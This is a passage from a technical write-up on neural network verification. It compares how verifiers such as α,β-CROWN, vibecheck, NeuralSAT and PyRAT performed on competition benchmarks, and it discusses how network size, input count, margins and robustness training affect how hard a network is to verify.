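| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard width | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
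| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the standard network appears almost six points more robust than the wide one, but their ranges overlap so much that the wide network could be more robust. Here, a 5% timeout rate is enough to prevent a comparison between two training runs.

For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 of these instances, 18 of which had timed out in the original runs. α,β-CROWN solved 38, vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but proved nothing, even though the selection included 12 instances that α,β-CROWN had originally solved within ten seconds.

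### Predicting the better balance

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In one benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties let only a single pixel change. Another benchmark concerns the stability of a drone controller that has six inputs and, according to Ladner and colleagues, 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved 68 properties in that benchmark. No other tool proved any, though PyRAT and NNV could run the network well enough to find counterexamples.

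The number of inputs is a more useful guide, mainly for ruling out enumeration. nnenum matched the winner on ACAS Xu and linearizenn, which have five and four inputs, but fell behind on safenlp, which has 30. The input count isn't enough on its own, since a large enough network with only two inputs can still produce too many patterns to enumerate, as the lattice networks show.

The margin determines whether splitting is needed. Ladner and colleagues don't report margins, but SuperSimple's results are a rough substitute, because a single merged bound succeeds only when the margin is larger than the error from merging. By that measure, almost every true malbeware property has a large enough margin, but most linearizenn properties don't. The error depends on how many neurons are unstable, which is why SuperSimple failed on most of the rewritten relusplitter networks even though their true margins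 hadn't changed.

Training affects both quantities. The CIFAR-10 classifiers trained for changes of 8/255 timed out far less often than those trained for 2/255, even though the verifier had to cover a larger set of images. Stronger robustness training made them easier to bound but less accurate on unaltered images (about 57%, compared with 84%). *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu et al., 2025) instead trains neurons to behave consistently, which leaves fewer of them unstable and tightens the network's bounds. The resulting networks remained verifiable as the allowed change grew, unlike those from the other training methods tested.
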